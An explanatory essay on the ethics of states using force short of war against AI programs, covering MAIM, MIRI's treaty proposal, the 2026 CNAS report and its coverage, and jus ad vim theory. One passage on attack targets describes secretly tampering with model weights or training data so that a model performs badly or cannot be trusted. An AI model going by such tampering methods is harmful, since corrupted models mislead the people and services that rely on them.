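# Force short of war against AI programs: the ethics of sabotage, cyberattack, chip seizure and sanctions

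## What is force short of war, and who proposes using it against AI programs?

Force short of war, or limited force, is coercion by a state that destroys, disables or kills, but on a much smaller scale and for a much shorter time than war. Examples include Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor, which was over in minutes, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that broke centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010 without any soldiers crossing a border. Most analysts trace Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Governments use limited force much more often than they go to war.

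Since 2023, a number of strategists and AI researchers have proposed using force short of war against AI programs, meaning the people, chips, data centers, data and models with which a state or company develops advanced AI. They worry that such programs will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, and then to superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate all the others, or might lose control of it. If either fear is sound, wrecking a data center seems to do little harm compared with the alternatives. Whether it is also easier to justify morally than a war is a separate question.

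### The moral tests for war

Just war theory, a body of thought that began mostly with Christian writers and is now largely secular, asks when killing in war is permissible. It treats the decision to fight separately from the fighting. *Jus ad bellum* covers the decision and has six tests; *jus in bello* covers conduct once force is in use and has two rules. (Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, listed only three of the six: authority, just cause and right intention. Later writers added the rest.)

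Suppose a neighboring state sends troops across the border and occupies a mining town. The government that lost the town is considering war.

Just cause requires a wrong grave enough to justify war. The occupation qualifies, but a dispute over the price of ore would not. Legitimate authority means that only a body entitled to decide on war may do so, so the government may send the army but the mining company may not send its guards. Right intention means that the war must really aim at undoing the wrong, so the government may not use it to seize the neighbor's coalfields. Under last resort, the government must first try any peaceful means with a real prospect of working, such as mediation or a trade embargo. It also needs a reasonable chance of success, because it should not send soldiers to die for a town they cannot retake. Proportionality requires weighing the harm of the whole war against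 the good it would do. If freeing a town of 5,000 people would probably kill 50,000, the government may have to accept the loss and negotiate.

On the traditional view a war has to pass all six, and failing one makes it unjust.

Once fighting begins, discrimination allows the army to aim only at legitimate targets. Its gunners may shell the occupying troops but not apartment blocks in the neighbor's capital. Proportionality applies again, this time to each attack. If an enemy mortar crew sets up beside the town's clinic, the gunners must weigh the benefit of stopping the mortar against the deaths of the patients they would probably kill. Traditional theorists hold that these two rules bind both armies, including the one that invaded unjustly.

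In a smaller case, the neighbor occupies nothing but fires one shell at a customs post, and the government considers answering with one strike on the gun. Hardly anyone would call that a war, though it may well kill someone. Theorists designed the six tests for decisions that could lead to mass killing, and it isn't obvious that a single strike should have to pass the same tests. The American philosopher Michael Walzer suggested that such cases need their own theory, *jus ad vim*, a set of moral tests for resorting to limited force.

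The tests are hard to apply to an AI program for a different reason. The program has not occupied a town or shelled a customs post, and the people who want to stop it fear what it will make possible later.

### The measures, from espionage to a strike

The proposals draw on much the same list of measures. The table puts them in rough order of severity.

| Measure | Effect on the AI program | Destroys or denies? | Danger to life |
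|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reveals what a rival is building, or copies it | Neither | Very small, except to the spies |
| Targeted sanctions and export controls | Cut named firms or people off from chips, tools, money or services | Denies | Small if they stay narrow |
| Seizure of chips | Takes hardware away from the program, for example in transit | Denies | Small unless someone resists |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoils hardware, data or a model | Destroys or degrades | Usually small, larger if machinery fails dangerously |
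| Destructive cyberattack | Disables equipment through computer networks, often visibly | Destroys or disables | Moderate, because power systems also serve homes and hospitals |
| Strike on a data center | Wrecks the building and what is in it | Destroys | High: staff, people nearby, and everyone at risk if war follows |

Sabotage, destructive cyberattacks and strikes are plainly limited force. Espionage isn't, since the victim loses only its secrets. Nor are sanctions and export controls, which refuse a rival something it wants to buy. Espionage, sanctions and export controls still belong in the discussion, because judging whether force was a last resort means considering what else a state could have tried, and because each of these measures can prepare the way for the next. For example, a state needs spies before it can sabotage anything.

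Chip seizure is hard to classify. Customs officers who impound a smuggled shipment in their own port are enforcing the law, but a navy that boards a foreign ship to take the same chips is using armed men against people who may fight back, even if nobody gets hurt.

Denial is easier to reverse than destruction, which gives it a clear moral advantage. If a state turns out to have been wrong about the threat, it can lift a sanction or return seized chips, but a ruined data center has to be rebuilt, and workers killed in the attack cannot be brought back. This matters a good deal when the evidence is poor, as evidence about a rival's secret AI work often will be.

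The order in the table holds only for typical cases. A cyberattack that blacks out a city in winter could easily kill more people than a missile that hits an empty building at night, and sanctions broad enough to ruin an economy can do more harm than either. How much justification a measure needs therefore depends more on what the particular operation would do, and to whom, than on the type of measure.

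### What there is to attack

Chips are the obvious target because they are scarce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that developers train frontier AI on many thousands of advanced chips, which only a handful of companies can manufacture. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. A state that loses its chips cannot quickly replace them, though it can commandeer any that survive elsewhere in its economy. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses a quantitative model to estimate that even extensive attacks on chips would cause a delay of about one to five years.

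An attacker could also target a data center's electricity or cooling. The largest data centers use as much power as a city and need heavy cooling equipment to remove the heat. Cutting off either one stops the work and may leave the chips unharmed. Cutting the power limits the harm to the data center only if the supply serves no one else. Many sites draw on a public grid, and the attacker is then also responsible for the effects on homes, clinics and water pumps on the same lines.

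A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The owner still has the file if a thief copies it, and probably has backups if an attacker deletes it. Secretly tampering with the weights or the training data can do more damage than deletion, leaving a model that performs badly or that its owners cannot trust. This does not kill anyone directly, but a hospital or an air-traffic system might later use the corrupted model, and a saboteur who no longer knows where it is being used cannot control the harm.

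Targeting staff is the hardest to justify morally. Sanctions can bar named researchers from traveling or receiving foreign money, and a rival can try to recruit them. States have also killed scientists to slow a weapons program, as Israel did when it attacked Iran in June 2025. Most AI researchers are civilians who work for companies and write software with mostly peaceful uses. The principle of discrimination would seem to protect them, unless their work makes them liable, meaning that through their own conduct they have lost the right not to suffer a given harm.

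Of these targets, a big data center is the most exposed. It stays in one place, and people can find it by satellite or by its power lines and cooling plant. It is an industrial building, so an attacker can do without the special weapons needed to attack a buried nuclear facility. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

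The physical exposure of data centers doesn't settle whether attacking them is right, and their shared use makes the question harder. A commercial data center may train an advanced model in one hall while it runs payroll, hospital records and bank transfers in another, and destroying the building would destroy those services too. Barnett and Scher observe that rivals can probably see and reach each other's AI projects fairly easily today, because training takes so much hardware, but they warn that this could change.

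### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They coined the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, for a situation in which rivals deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Their strategy also calls for states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

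The argument starts from two outcomes a state might fear when a rival races ahead. In one, the rival gains control of an AI far more capable than anyone else's, and every other state's survival then depends on its goodwill. In the other, the rival hurries, loses control of its AI, and puts everybody in danger. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the argument (ASI is artificial superintelligence), concludes that in either case states trying to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects."

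These two fears justify different actions. Fear of dominance gives a state a reason to stop its rivals but not itself. Loss of control would hurt everyone, including the citizens of the country that built the AI, so a state acting on this fear should be equally worried by a reckless laboratory at home or in an allied country. If it bombs a rival's data center over safety while its own companies run the same risks, its claim to right intention looks weak.

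Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of responses. It begins with espionage to learn what a rival is doing, followed by covert sabotage and then open cyberattacks on the machinery that keeps a data center running. If those failed, a state might bomb the data center, although the three authors think this would probably be unnecessary. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. Force at that level is no longer limited in any useful sense, and the ordinary tests for war apply in full.

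The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. The likeness is only partial, because a nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone, once an AI project begins to look like a bid for dominance. In practice, the state doing the sabotage will decide when that point has come. The whole world could see the troops in the mining-town example, but outsiders may struggle to tell an AI project that is about to become dangerous from one that is about to become profitable.

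MAIM is meant as both a description and advice, which often causes confusion. The description is that the great powers already live under MAIM, because sabotage is relatively easy and each has strong reasons to resort to it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy largely reads the paper this way, as a forecast that frightened powers will forcibly stop their rivals with cyberattacks or even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The advice is for states to keep this condition stable. They should make the escalation ladder clear so that nobody mistakes a small attack for the start of a war, and put data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

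Evidence about how states behave could confirm the forecast without supporting the advice. Burglars will probably rob an unlocked shop, which is a good reason to buy a lock but doesn't justify the burglary. The word "may" in "may preventively sabotage" is ambiguous, since it can mean either that states might do this or that they are allowed to. Only the second meaning needs a moral defense, and neither the ladder nor the comparison with nuclear deterrence provides one.

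There is also a gap between threatening sabotage and carrying it out. If the threat works, no one attacks anything, and defenders of MAIM can say that they are recommending peace through caution. But a threat deters only if the rival believes it, which means that a state must prepare the attack and be ready to go through with it. The moral case for the threat therefore leans on the moral case for the act, at least in part. (Philosophers had a long argument over exactly this point about nuclear weapons and never settled it.)

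Barnett and Scher treat a MAIM-like world, which they call "Threat of Sabotage", as one of four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They find some merit in it because AI development slows down and states need not cooperate much. But they rate its risk of war as high, level with a scenario in which the US government races for AI supremacy, and its risk of losing control of AI as middling. It also depends on a narrow range of security, in which each project is secure enough to keep terrorists out but vulnerable enough for a rival state to monitor and sabotage. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, and they openly prefer another scenario. They don't want to rely on sabotage to contain superintelligence, even though they take its danger at least as seriously as MAIM's inventors do. Strategists dispute whether MAIM would work.

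### Enforcing a treaty by force

In the scenario Barnett and Scher favor, states agree to jointly build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and halt it everywhere if they decide to. Barnett and Scher consider the risk of war low in this scenario, which relies mostly on inspection and controls on specialized chips. But such an agreement still needs a way to deal with a state that continues development anyway, and people around MIRI have proposed one.

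Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case first and most bluntly. In a March 2023 essay for *TIME* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, other states should be willing to destroy the data center by airstrike, and should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium. The passage caused an uproar. Some readers took it as a call for violence by anyone alarmed about AI, but Yudkowsky rejected that reading. He was talking about governments enforcing an international agreement, and he meant the rule to apply to every country, including his own.

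MIRI later turned the idea into a model treaty, published in 2025, that lets member states take "protective actions" against anyone who is building superintelligence or is about to, whether or not their state has joined. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, members must first try milder steps such as trade restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The treaty then allows cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military destruction of AI hardware, but forbids members to use these measures as a pretext for conquest or regime change.

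That clause includes several of the just war tests. The draft explicitly requires last resort and proportionality, and its ban on pretexts amounts to the test of right intention. A treaty also helps with legitimate authority. Under MAIM, each state judges its rival's program and acts on that judgment, whereas a treaty can set a common definition of what is dangerous in advance. It also lets a suspected state clear itself by opening its data centers to inspectors.

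These advantages are strongest against a state that signed and then cheated, since it agreed to the rules and to the penalty. They are much weaker against a state that never signed, which is the case Yudkowsky singled out. Governments cannot bind another state to a rule merely by agreeing on it among themselves. Against an outsider, the members would have to rely on the claim that its program threatens their lives, which is the same claim a single state would make under MAIM. A large membership might make the claim more believable, particularly if the members had given up the same technology themselves, but it would not prove the claim true.

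### The CNAS report and the headlines about bombing

A garbled version of the idea reached a much wider public in September 2026. On August 27, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a prominent Washington think tank, had published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, the deputy director of its Indo-Pacific program and a former national security staffer in the Obama administration. The report assumes, without predicting, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how competition between the United States and China would develop from there.

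Much of Stokes's report questions the more dramatic assumptions about AGI. Stokes argues that building it would not automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power at a bearable cost, and might fail. Stokes also doubts that China is single-mindedly chasing AGI. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. If Stokes is right, the case for destroying a rival's data centers is weaker, because MAIM is driven by the fear that a rival will use AGI to become dominant.

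The report ends with nine recommendations, none of which is a strike on China. The one that caused the trouble is for the US government to hold a scenario exercise about a Chinese push for AGI, covering when and how Washington might step in to stop it. The report also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first, and calls for diplomatic channels with allies and with China. It notes that prospects for such talks had improved after the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

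Officials run scenario exercises, which are structured rehearsals, for many events they hope never to see. The research organization RAND has been holding a series about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants face an invented crisis for American security, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through what it means for the country. Taking part does not commit the government to anything, and the kind of exercise Stokes wants might well end with the players deciding that every forcible option is worse than doing nothing.

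Stokes's report discusses forcible options that a "laggard state" could use against a leader in AGI, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The laggard might try sabotage, by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." The report also considers strikes on data centers, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. Stokes wrote that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes the report as calling a strike the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

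That verdict was mostly missing from the headlines. On September 4, Wilkins summed up the idea on the website Futurism as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens." A day later, The Star published *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), though the line under the headline mentioned only espionage and cyber options. By September 11, TechRadar had dropped the word "consider" and run a story by Collins (2026) under the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented as the former official's words.

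Stokes recommended planning for an intervention, with a strike as one option, but did not recommend carrying out a strike. Planning has risks, because a government that has rehearsed an option finds it easier to choose, and a rival that hears of the rehearsal may prepare for the worst. But a government that has never considered the question could do worse if it had to improvise in a crisis. At an online event after the report came out, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. It is sensible to ask this early, because the report warns that AGI might arrive gradually and without outsiders being able to observe it. The agencies could then wait for a clear signal that never comes, or act on a false one.

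The version of the proposal that reached Chinese readers included bombing. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, replied that if the United States struck Chinese data centers, China would not confine its retaliation to the Asia-Pacific and would fire missiles at the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網, in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, and a commentator's threats are poor evidence of what Beijing would do. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, also warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He further objected that the United States would be attacking data centers for what someone might, or might not, do with them in the future, an objection that would hold even if China never retaliated.

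## Why might limited force need less justification than war?

The case for a separate theory of limited force came out of the debate over the Iraq War. In *Arguing About War*, a lecture that previewed the new preface to his book *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (2006) argued that the American invasion of March 2003 had been unnecessary because milder measures were already working. Since 1991, when a coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, outside powers had contained Saddam Hussein's government with an embargo, UN weapons inspections and two no-fly zones, large areas where foreign patrols stopped Iraqi aircraft from flying. Walzer credits this containment with preventing mass murder and the development of forbidden weapons.

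Containment of Iraq also involved a good deal of force. Walzer acknowledges that international law treats stopping ships at sea or bombing a radar site as an act of war, but he thinks it is common sense that such acts are very different from actual warfare. He invites his audience to compare Iraq before and after March 2003. In the published preface, he also lists pinpoint air strikes and CIA operations among such measures. He argues that because these measures lack war's "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences," the theory that governs them can be more permissive than just war theory, though not overly so.

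The tests for war are strict because war risks mass killing, so a government that uses a much less dangerous measure has less to justify.

Walzer rejects preventive war, which answers a threat that may arise later, but thinks the arguments against it don't apply to preventive force short of war. In his view, a state may use limited force against a brutal regime that has attacked or massacred people before and gives reason to think it will do so again. After the lecture, someone asked whether the Allies could have gone to war with Nazi Germany in the 1930s if Hitler had not yet seized any territory. Walzer said no, but added that limited force might have been justified. He also said that Israel would be justified in using limited force to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, given what Iran's leaders were saying, though he doubted that Israel could do it.

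Walzer also says that states must shield civilians from limited force as they would in war, and that no blockade may deprive people of food and medicine. A former British diplomat in the audience, who had handled Iraq at the United Nations from 1998 to 2002, asked him whether an Iraqi killed by American bombs in 2003 was in a clearer moral position than one of the several hundred thousand who had perhaps died under sanctions. (The number is disputed.) Walzer replied that he had said the sanctions succeeded, which doesn't answer the question. If limited force is easier to justify because it does less harm, a measure that kills as many people as a war should not face easier tests than war does.

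The phrase "short of war" is also ambiguous. Ford, in *Jus ad Vim and the Just Use of Lethal Force-Short-of-War* (2013), asks whether it describes an act or its setting. A commando raid might be the same act in wartime and in peacetime, yet call for different rules. Ford compares Israel's 1976 raid at Entebbe in Uganda, which freed 102 hostages, with the Pacific War against Japan. Ford considers both justified but the war morally worse, because it consisted of many battles and killed far more people, including many who had done nothing wrong, whereas the commandos aimed at the kidnappers. The moral difference between limited force and war therefore depends partly on who is killed as well as how many.

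### Rewriting the tests for war

Walzer only sketched the theory. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013), made the first systematic attempt to develop it, by adjusting each of the tests for war. They wrote at the height of President Obama's drone campaign against al-Qaeda and wanted rules for what governments were already doing. They cite a Council on Foreign Relations count of 36 small American military operations between 1991 and mid-2009, none of which aimed to defeat an army or hold territory.

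Their article covers only military action. A note excludes sanctions, blockades and cyberattacks, which include most of the measures strategists propose against AI programs, so applying the theory to those measures means extending it.

Brunstetter and Braun keep the traditional view that only defense of oneself or others can justify force, but they interpret defense more broadly. In their view, a state may respond with limited force to a wrong too small to justify a war, such as a terrorist bombing, an attack on an embassy or the kidnapping of its citizens. They also count an imminent terrorist attack, or a humanitarian catastrophe that is under way or about to begin, as a just cause.

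Suppose a militia blows up a state's embassy, killing eleven people, and then retreats to a region that the local government doesn't control. Invading the country would be far out of proportion to the attack, but if the state does nothing, the militia can try again. A theory with tests only for war gives the state little guidance beyond ruling out an invasion. Brunstetter and Braun would say that the state has just cause for limited force, but must still pass the other tests before using it.

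The last-resort requirement is also looser for limited force. The state must first try nonviolent measures, such as freezing the militia's money or working with the local police, but need not pursue them as far as it would before a war. It may use force once there is an imminent threat that policing can't deal with. Brunstetter and Braun admit that there is "no exact science" to deciding when that is. They are stricter than Walzer because they require an imminent threat, whereas he would let a state act on a regime's bad record and a reasonable fear of what it may do next.

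Brunstetter and Braun also disagree with Walzer about what follows when limited force fails. Walzer remarked that force short of war "obviously comes before war itself." Taken as a rule, this would mean that each failed air strike left one fewer option to try before war, and so brought war closer to passing the test of last resort. Brunstetter and Braun want governments to treat limited force as an alternative to war, not as a first step towards it. If the raid on the militia fails, that doesn't show that an invasion has become justified.

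### Probability of escalation

Brunstetter and Braun find proportionality more difficult. They doubt that governments can reliably calculate the harms and benefits of force, and they worry that a favorable calculation too easily becomes a justification for attacking. They would have a government define success, identify which action could achieve it, and determine the most force the situation can justify. The government may not treat that maximum as a starting point for escalation.

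Since limited force succeeds only if it avoids a war, they add a test called probability of escalation, which is the probability that hostilities will rise to the level of war. If that probability is high, a government must justify the use of limited force under the stricter tests for war. The government also has to keep reassessing the risk for as long as the operation lasts, because it can rise.

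The new test follows from Walzer's argument. Limited force faces easier tests because it avoids the catastrophes of war, and an attack that will probably start a war lacks that advantage.

Brunstetter and Braun don't say what probability of war is too high, and their wording doesn't distinguish between small wars and catastrophic ones. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war is far worse than a 60 percent chance of a border skirmish that grows into a small war, but only the second probability is high. A sensible government would have to consider how bad the war would be as well as how likely it is, which brings back some of the calculation that Brunstetter and Braun distrust.

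They concede that the test is ambiguous in practice. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen seemed unlikely to cause a war with either country, since Yemen's government consented and Pakistan's did so tacitly. But the strikes might help terrorists recruit and provoke them to retaliate, and a definition of escalation limited to war doesn't cover these risks. In Libya in 2011, NATO began with a no-fly zone to protect civilians and ended up pursuing regime change. An operation can therefore pass the test when it starts and later go beyond the aims that justified it.

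Brunstetter and Braun make an exception for weapons of mass destruction. If Iran were about to acquire nuclear weapons, or Syria were losing control of its chemical arsenal, they think a state should try limited uses of force that had a good chance of removing the threat, "even if their failure would lead to a war." They leave open whether one state could do this alone, what to do about a threat that is looming but not yet imminent, and how to keep the threat from coming back.

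This exception is the part of the article that matters most for AI, because someone who fears a rival's superintelligence will naturally want to use it. It is also the weakest part of the theory. The escalation test is supposed to keep limited force from causing wars, but the exception suspends it in disputes over the most dangerous weapons, where a war could be worst. The two remaining conditions, an imminent threat and a good chance of success, are then nearly the only limits on the use of force.

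### Where the theory is stricter

A theory that only relaxed the tests for war would be easy to abuse, so Brunstetter and Braun tighten several of them, starting with discrimination, the rule protecting civilians. Just war theory sometimes excuses killing civilians. Under the doctrine of double effect, an attacker may cause civilian deaths that it foresees but does not intend, if the military goal is important enough. Walzer also argues that leaders may break that rule in a supreme emergency, when their whole community faces destruction. Brunstetter and Braun would allow neither excuse when force is limited. Limited force responds to a smaller wrong than war does, which justifies less harm to bystanders, and civilian deaths make escalation more likely.

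They don't fully keep to this position. They say that drone strikes inevitably kill some civilians, and they list the acceptable number among their unanswered questions. Ford is more definite, and suggests either forbidding foreseeable civilian deaths or allowing only as many as people would accept in an ordinary police operation. Ford also suggests requiring better evidence that the target is a threat, and a separate last-resort test for each operation. The aim is to stop soldiers' unusual permission to kill in war from becoming normal outside it.

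Right intention becomes narrower too. A state using limited force should aim to end a specific threat while doing as little damage as possible. Drone strikes and no-fly zones are unlikely to bring down dictators or spread democracy on their own, so a government that uses them for that purpose has chosen the wrong means or plans to use greater force later. Walzer allows a broader intention. He would not let a state impose democracy by limited force, but he thinks it can "aim at containment but hope for regime change" and design its policy to help bring that change about.

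Brunstetter and Braun consider several options for who may authorize limited force. A state could act alone in self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but states judging their own cases tend to underrate the harm they do to others. A broad coalition would be better, because wide support among governments is some evidence that the level of force is right, while very little support is a warning. The strictest option is to require UN Security Council approval every time, but a veto could then block a justified action.

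Brunstetter and Braun would normally require Security Council approval for limited force, but would let states argue for exceptions in hard cases or when the process is flawed. Oddly, a state would then usually need the Council's permission for a single strike, though on the traditional view it can go to war on its own authority. And because the United States and China both have a veto, the Council would not approve an attack on an American or Chinese data center, so any such attack would have to be justified as an exception.

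Brunstetter and Braun also ask whether international law should change to accommodate limited force, and how to count harms such as lasting psychological trauma. The philosophers C. A. J. Coady and Helen Frowe doubt that limited force needs a separate theory.

### Brunstetter's fuller theory

Brunstetter developed the article into a book, *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force* (2021), in which two maxims recur throughout. The presumption against escalation is a strong moral commitment not to move from limited force to war. The predisposition towards maximal restraint applies once force is in use and makes the rules of conduct stricter than those of war.

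Christian Braun (2022), in *But Is It Good Enough?*, explains that the maxims are meant to keep limited force between policing and war. Brunstetter built the theory for places where a government has partly lost control, such as the areas of Mali where heavily armed groups are too strong for the police, so it fits less easily when the target is a company or laboratory in a powerful state whose government is firmly in charge.

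The book also gives governments a procedure for choosing between limited force and war. Brunstetter calls it the Rubicon assessment, after the river Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC to start a civil war. A state uses the principle of last resort to decide whether it may use force at all, and the Rubicon assessment to decide how much. *Wading Knee-Deep into the Rubicon* (Brunstetter 2020), an essay on limited strikes, describes the choice as one between war, with all its losses and unpredictability, and limited force, which is less destructive and more predictable. In the embassy case, the government would compare a raid on the militia's camp with a campaign to take over the region. If the raid could deal with the threat, the campaign would be unjustified, even if the government could win it.

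Brunstetter starts his theory from the aftermath, with what limited force can achieve. War can sometimes aim at a full and just peace, with a new government and trials for war crimes. Limited force can usually manage only a "truncated victory," restoring a modest degree of order or containing a threat and leaving the rest to diplomats. Finlay (2023), in *Daniel R Brunstetter*, a review of Brunstetter's book, describes how the rest of the theory follows from this. Large ambitions went badly in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, so smaller goals are more realistic, and they justify less violence. Finlay notes that starting from the aftermath would be less persuasive to some theorists, who would put the goals of a war under just cause and right intention and keep the ethics of the aftermath for duties that remain once the fighting stops.

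Brunstetter's strictest rules for limited force concern targets. In war, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers almost anywhere in the war zone, even those who are asleep or eating lunch. Brunstetter would allow limited force only against people who pose an active threat. He would also give civilians more protection and add a principle of psychological risk, which takes mental harm into account.

The book is stricter about escalation than the article. Brunstetter now allows a state to override the presumption against escalation only in a humanitarian intervention, to protect innocent people when violence on the ground is getting worse. The 2013 exception for weapons of mass destruction, which he helped devise, doesn't fit this description, and neither would an attack on an AI program that has not harmed anyone.

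The table combines the article and the book.

| Test | For war | For limited force | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just cause | A grave wrong, such as an invasion or massacre | Smaller wrongs count too, such as an embassy bombing | Looser |
| Last resort | Try every peaceful means with a real prospect of working | Make some attempt at peaceful means | Looser |
| Probability of escalation | No separate test | Avoid force that is likely to lead to war | New |
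| Right intention | May extend to defeating a state | End or contain a specific threat | Tighter |
| Discrimination | Nearly any enemy soldier is a target | Only those who pose an active threat are targets | Tighter |
| Legitimate authority | The state may decide alone | Normally the Security Council decides | Tighter |

The looser tests apply to a state's reasons for using force, and the stricter ones mostly apply to how it uses force and to what end. Critics of the theory say that governments will welcome the looser tests and neglect the stricter ones, so low-level force will go on forever.

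### The Iraq no-fly zones

Walzer calls the no-fly zone in northern Iraq an excellent example of justified limited force. Iraq's no-fly zones lasted twelve years, long enough to assess more than once whether they were justified.

In March 1991, just after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, Kurds in the north and Shia in the south rose against Saddam Hussein. His forces crushed the uprisings with artillery and helicopter gunships, killing thousands. The United States, Britain and France banned Iraqi aircraft from the far north that April and from the south in August 1992, according to *Iraq* (2009), a British Ministry of Defence briefing on the no-fly zones.

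Just cause is easy to establish in the north. About 400,000 Kurds had fled to the mountains on the Turkish border, and almost all had returned home or moved to coalition camps by mid-July. A massacre on that scale would arguably have justified a war, so the looser test wasn't needed. The south better illustrates what the theory adds. The British government judged the need there "not sufficiently extreme to justify offensive action," but serious and likely to get worse. Brunstetter and Braun have this kind of case in mind, where a government has reason to use some force but not to invade.

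The zones probably met the last-resort test as well. In April 1991 the Security Council had demanded an end to the repression, but the repression continued in the south. On the Rubicon assessment, the main alternative at the level of war was to march on Baghdad, which the coalition had just decided against.

Authority for the patrols was shakier, because the Council's Resolution 688 condemned the repression but did not authorize force, and Britain relied on a claim of humanitarian necessity. Support also shrank. France left the northern patrols at the end of 1996 because the mission no longer had a direct humanitarian element, and it suspended its part in the southern ones in December 1998. If broad support is a sign that the level of force is right, the loss of French support weakened the evidence that the coalition's was.

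The zones' results fit the idea of a truncated victory. They prevented all-out air attacks, and the Kurds gained a degree of self-rule. But air patrols couldn't stop Iraqi security forces from persecuting people on the ground, or Saddam from sending troops into the Kurdish north in 1996 to help one Kurdish party against another.

The death toll was low for a war but not for an operation under stricter rules. Brunstetter and Braun cite Coady's figure of 300 civilian deaths, along with many Iraqi military deaths that nobody properly recorded. At first the pilots mostly answered Iraqi fire by attacking the gun or missile site responsible, which comes close to Brunstetter's rule about active threats. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days over its refusal to cooperate with weapons inspectors. Iraq stopped recognizing the no-fly zones and regularly fired on the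 patrols. The Clinton administration then allowed pilots to strike Iraqi air defenses more widely in January 1999. A government using the escalation test would have had to apply it again at that point, and the operation would have been harder to justify.

By the summer of 2002, patrols of the no-fly zones were also helping to prepare for an invasion of Iraq. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War Before the War* (2004) reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld directed pilots to answer Iraqi attacks by hitting fixed command and communications sites. Between June 2002 and the invasion in March 2003, they dropped 606 bombs on 391 targets. The American air commander later said that his forces would not have struck them if Iraq had stopped threatening or shooting at the patrols. That may be true, and the pilots had a right to defend themselves. But the bombing also broke up Iraq's air defenses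 before the ground war, and the magazine calls it an undeclared air campaign that prepared for the invasion.

That final stage fails the theory's central requirement that limited force be an alternative to war. It also fails to meet the concern about escalation, because a government preparing to invade can hardly claim that war is unlikely. The side flying the patrols was the one that escalated, a possibility planners can easily overlook when they concentrate on how the target will retaliate.

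Walzer partly blames the war on the states that did not help with containment. By the end the Americans were doing almost all the work, and a state that carries the burden alone will be tempted by a quick and radical way out. He argues that if more countries had been flying the patrols and enforcing the embargo, the United States would have found it much harder to abandon containment for war.

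## Is a separate ethics of limited force redundant?

Almost everyone who writes about limited force agrees that doing less harm requires less justification. Walzer, Brunstetter and Braun also say that limited force needs its own tests, with looser requirements for just cause and last resort. Several philosophers accept the point about harm but reject the separate tests.

A surgeon needs a much better reason to amputate a leg than to remove a mole, but the same rule governs both operations. Each should do the patient more good than harm, and no gentler treatment should work as well. Because this rule already requires a stronger reason for a more harmful operation, minor surgery has not needed a separate, looser code.

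If the tests for war scale with the harm that force would do, a government that wants to sabotage a rival's AI program cannot avoid them by pointing out that sabotage isn't war. It can argue only that the sabotage would do little harm, and it has to show that this is true.

### Frowe's argument

The best-known case against the separate list is Frowe's *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016), a reply to Brunstetter and Braun's 2013 article. Frowe argues that the ordinary tests, properly understood, already permit and restrict limited force as they should. She thinks *jus ad vim* seemed necessary only because Brunstetter and Braun had an implausible account of *jus ad bellum*.

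The scaling happens mostly in proportionality, which can weigh harms and goods of any size. It takes a far smaller good to outweigh the harm of a raid that will probably kill two people than that of an invasion that will probably kill 50,000. In the embassy case, proportionality therefore forbids an invasion but may well permit a raid on the militia's camp. Brunstetter and Braun wanted a new theory to reach this same result. Ford (2022), in *Jus Ad Vim*, summarizes Frowe as holding that jus ad vim adds nothing to the conventional understanding of proportionality.

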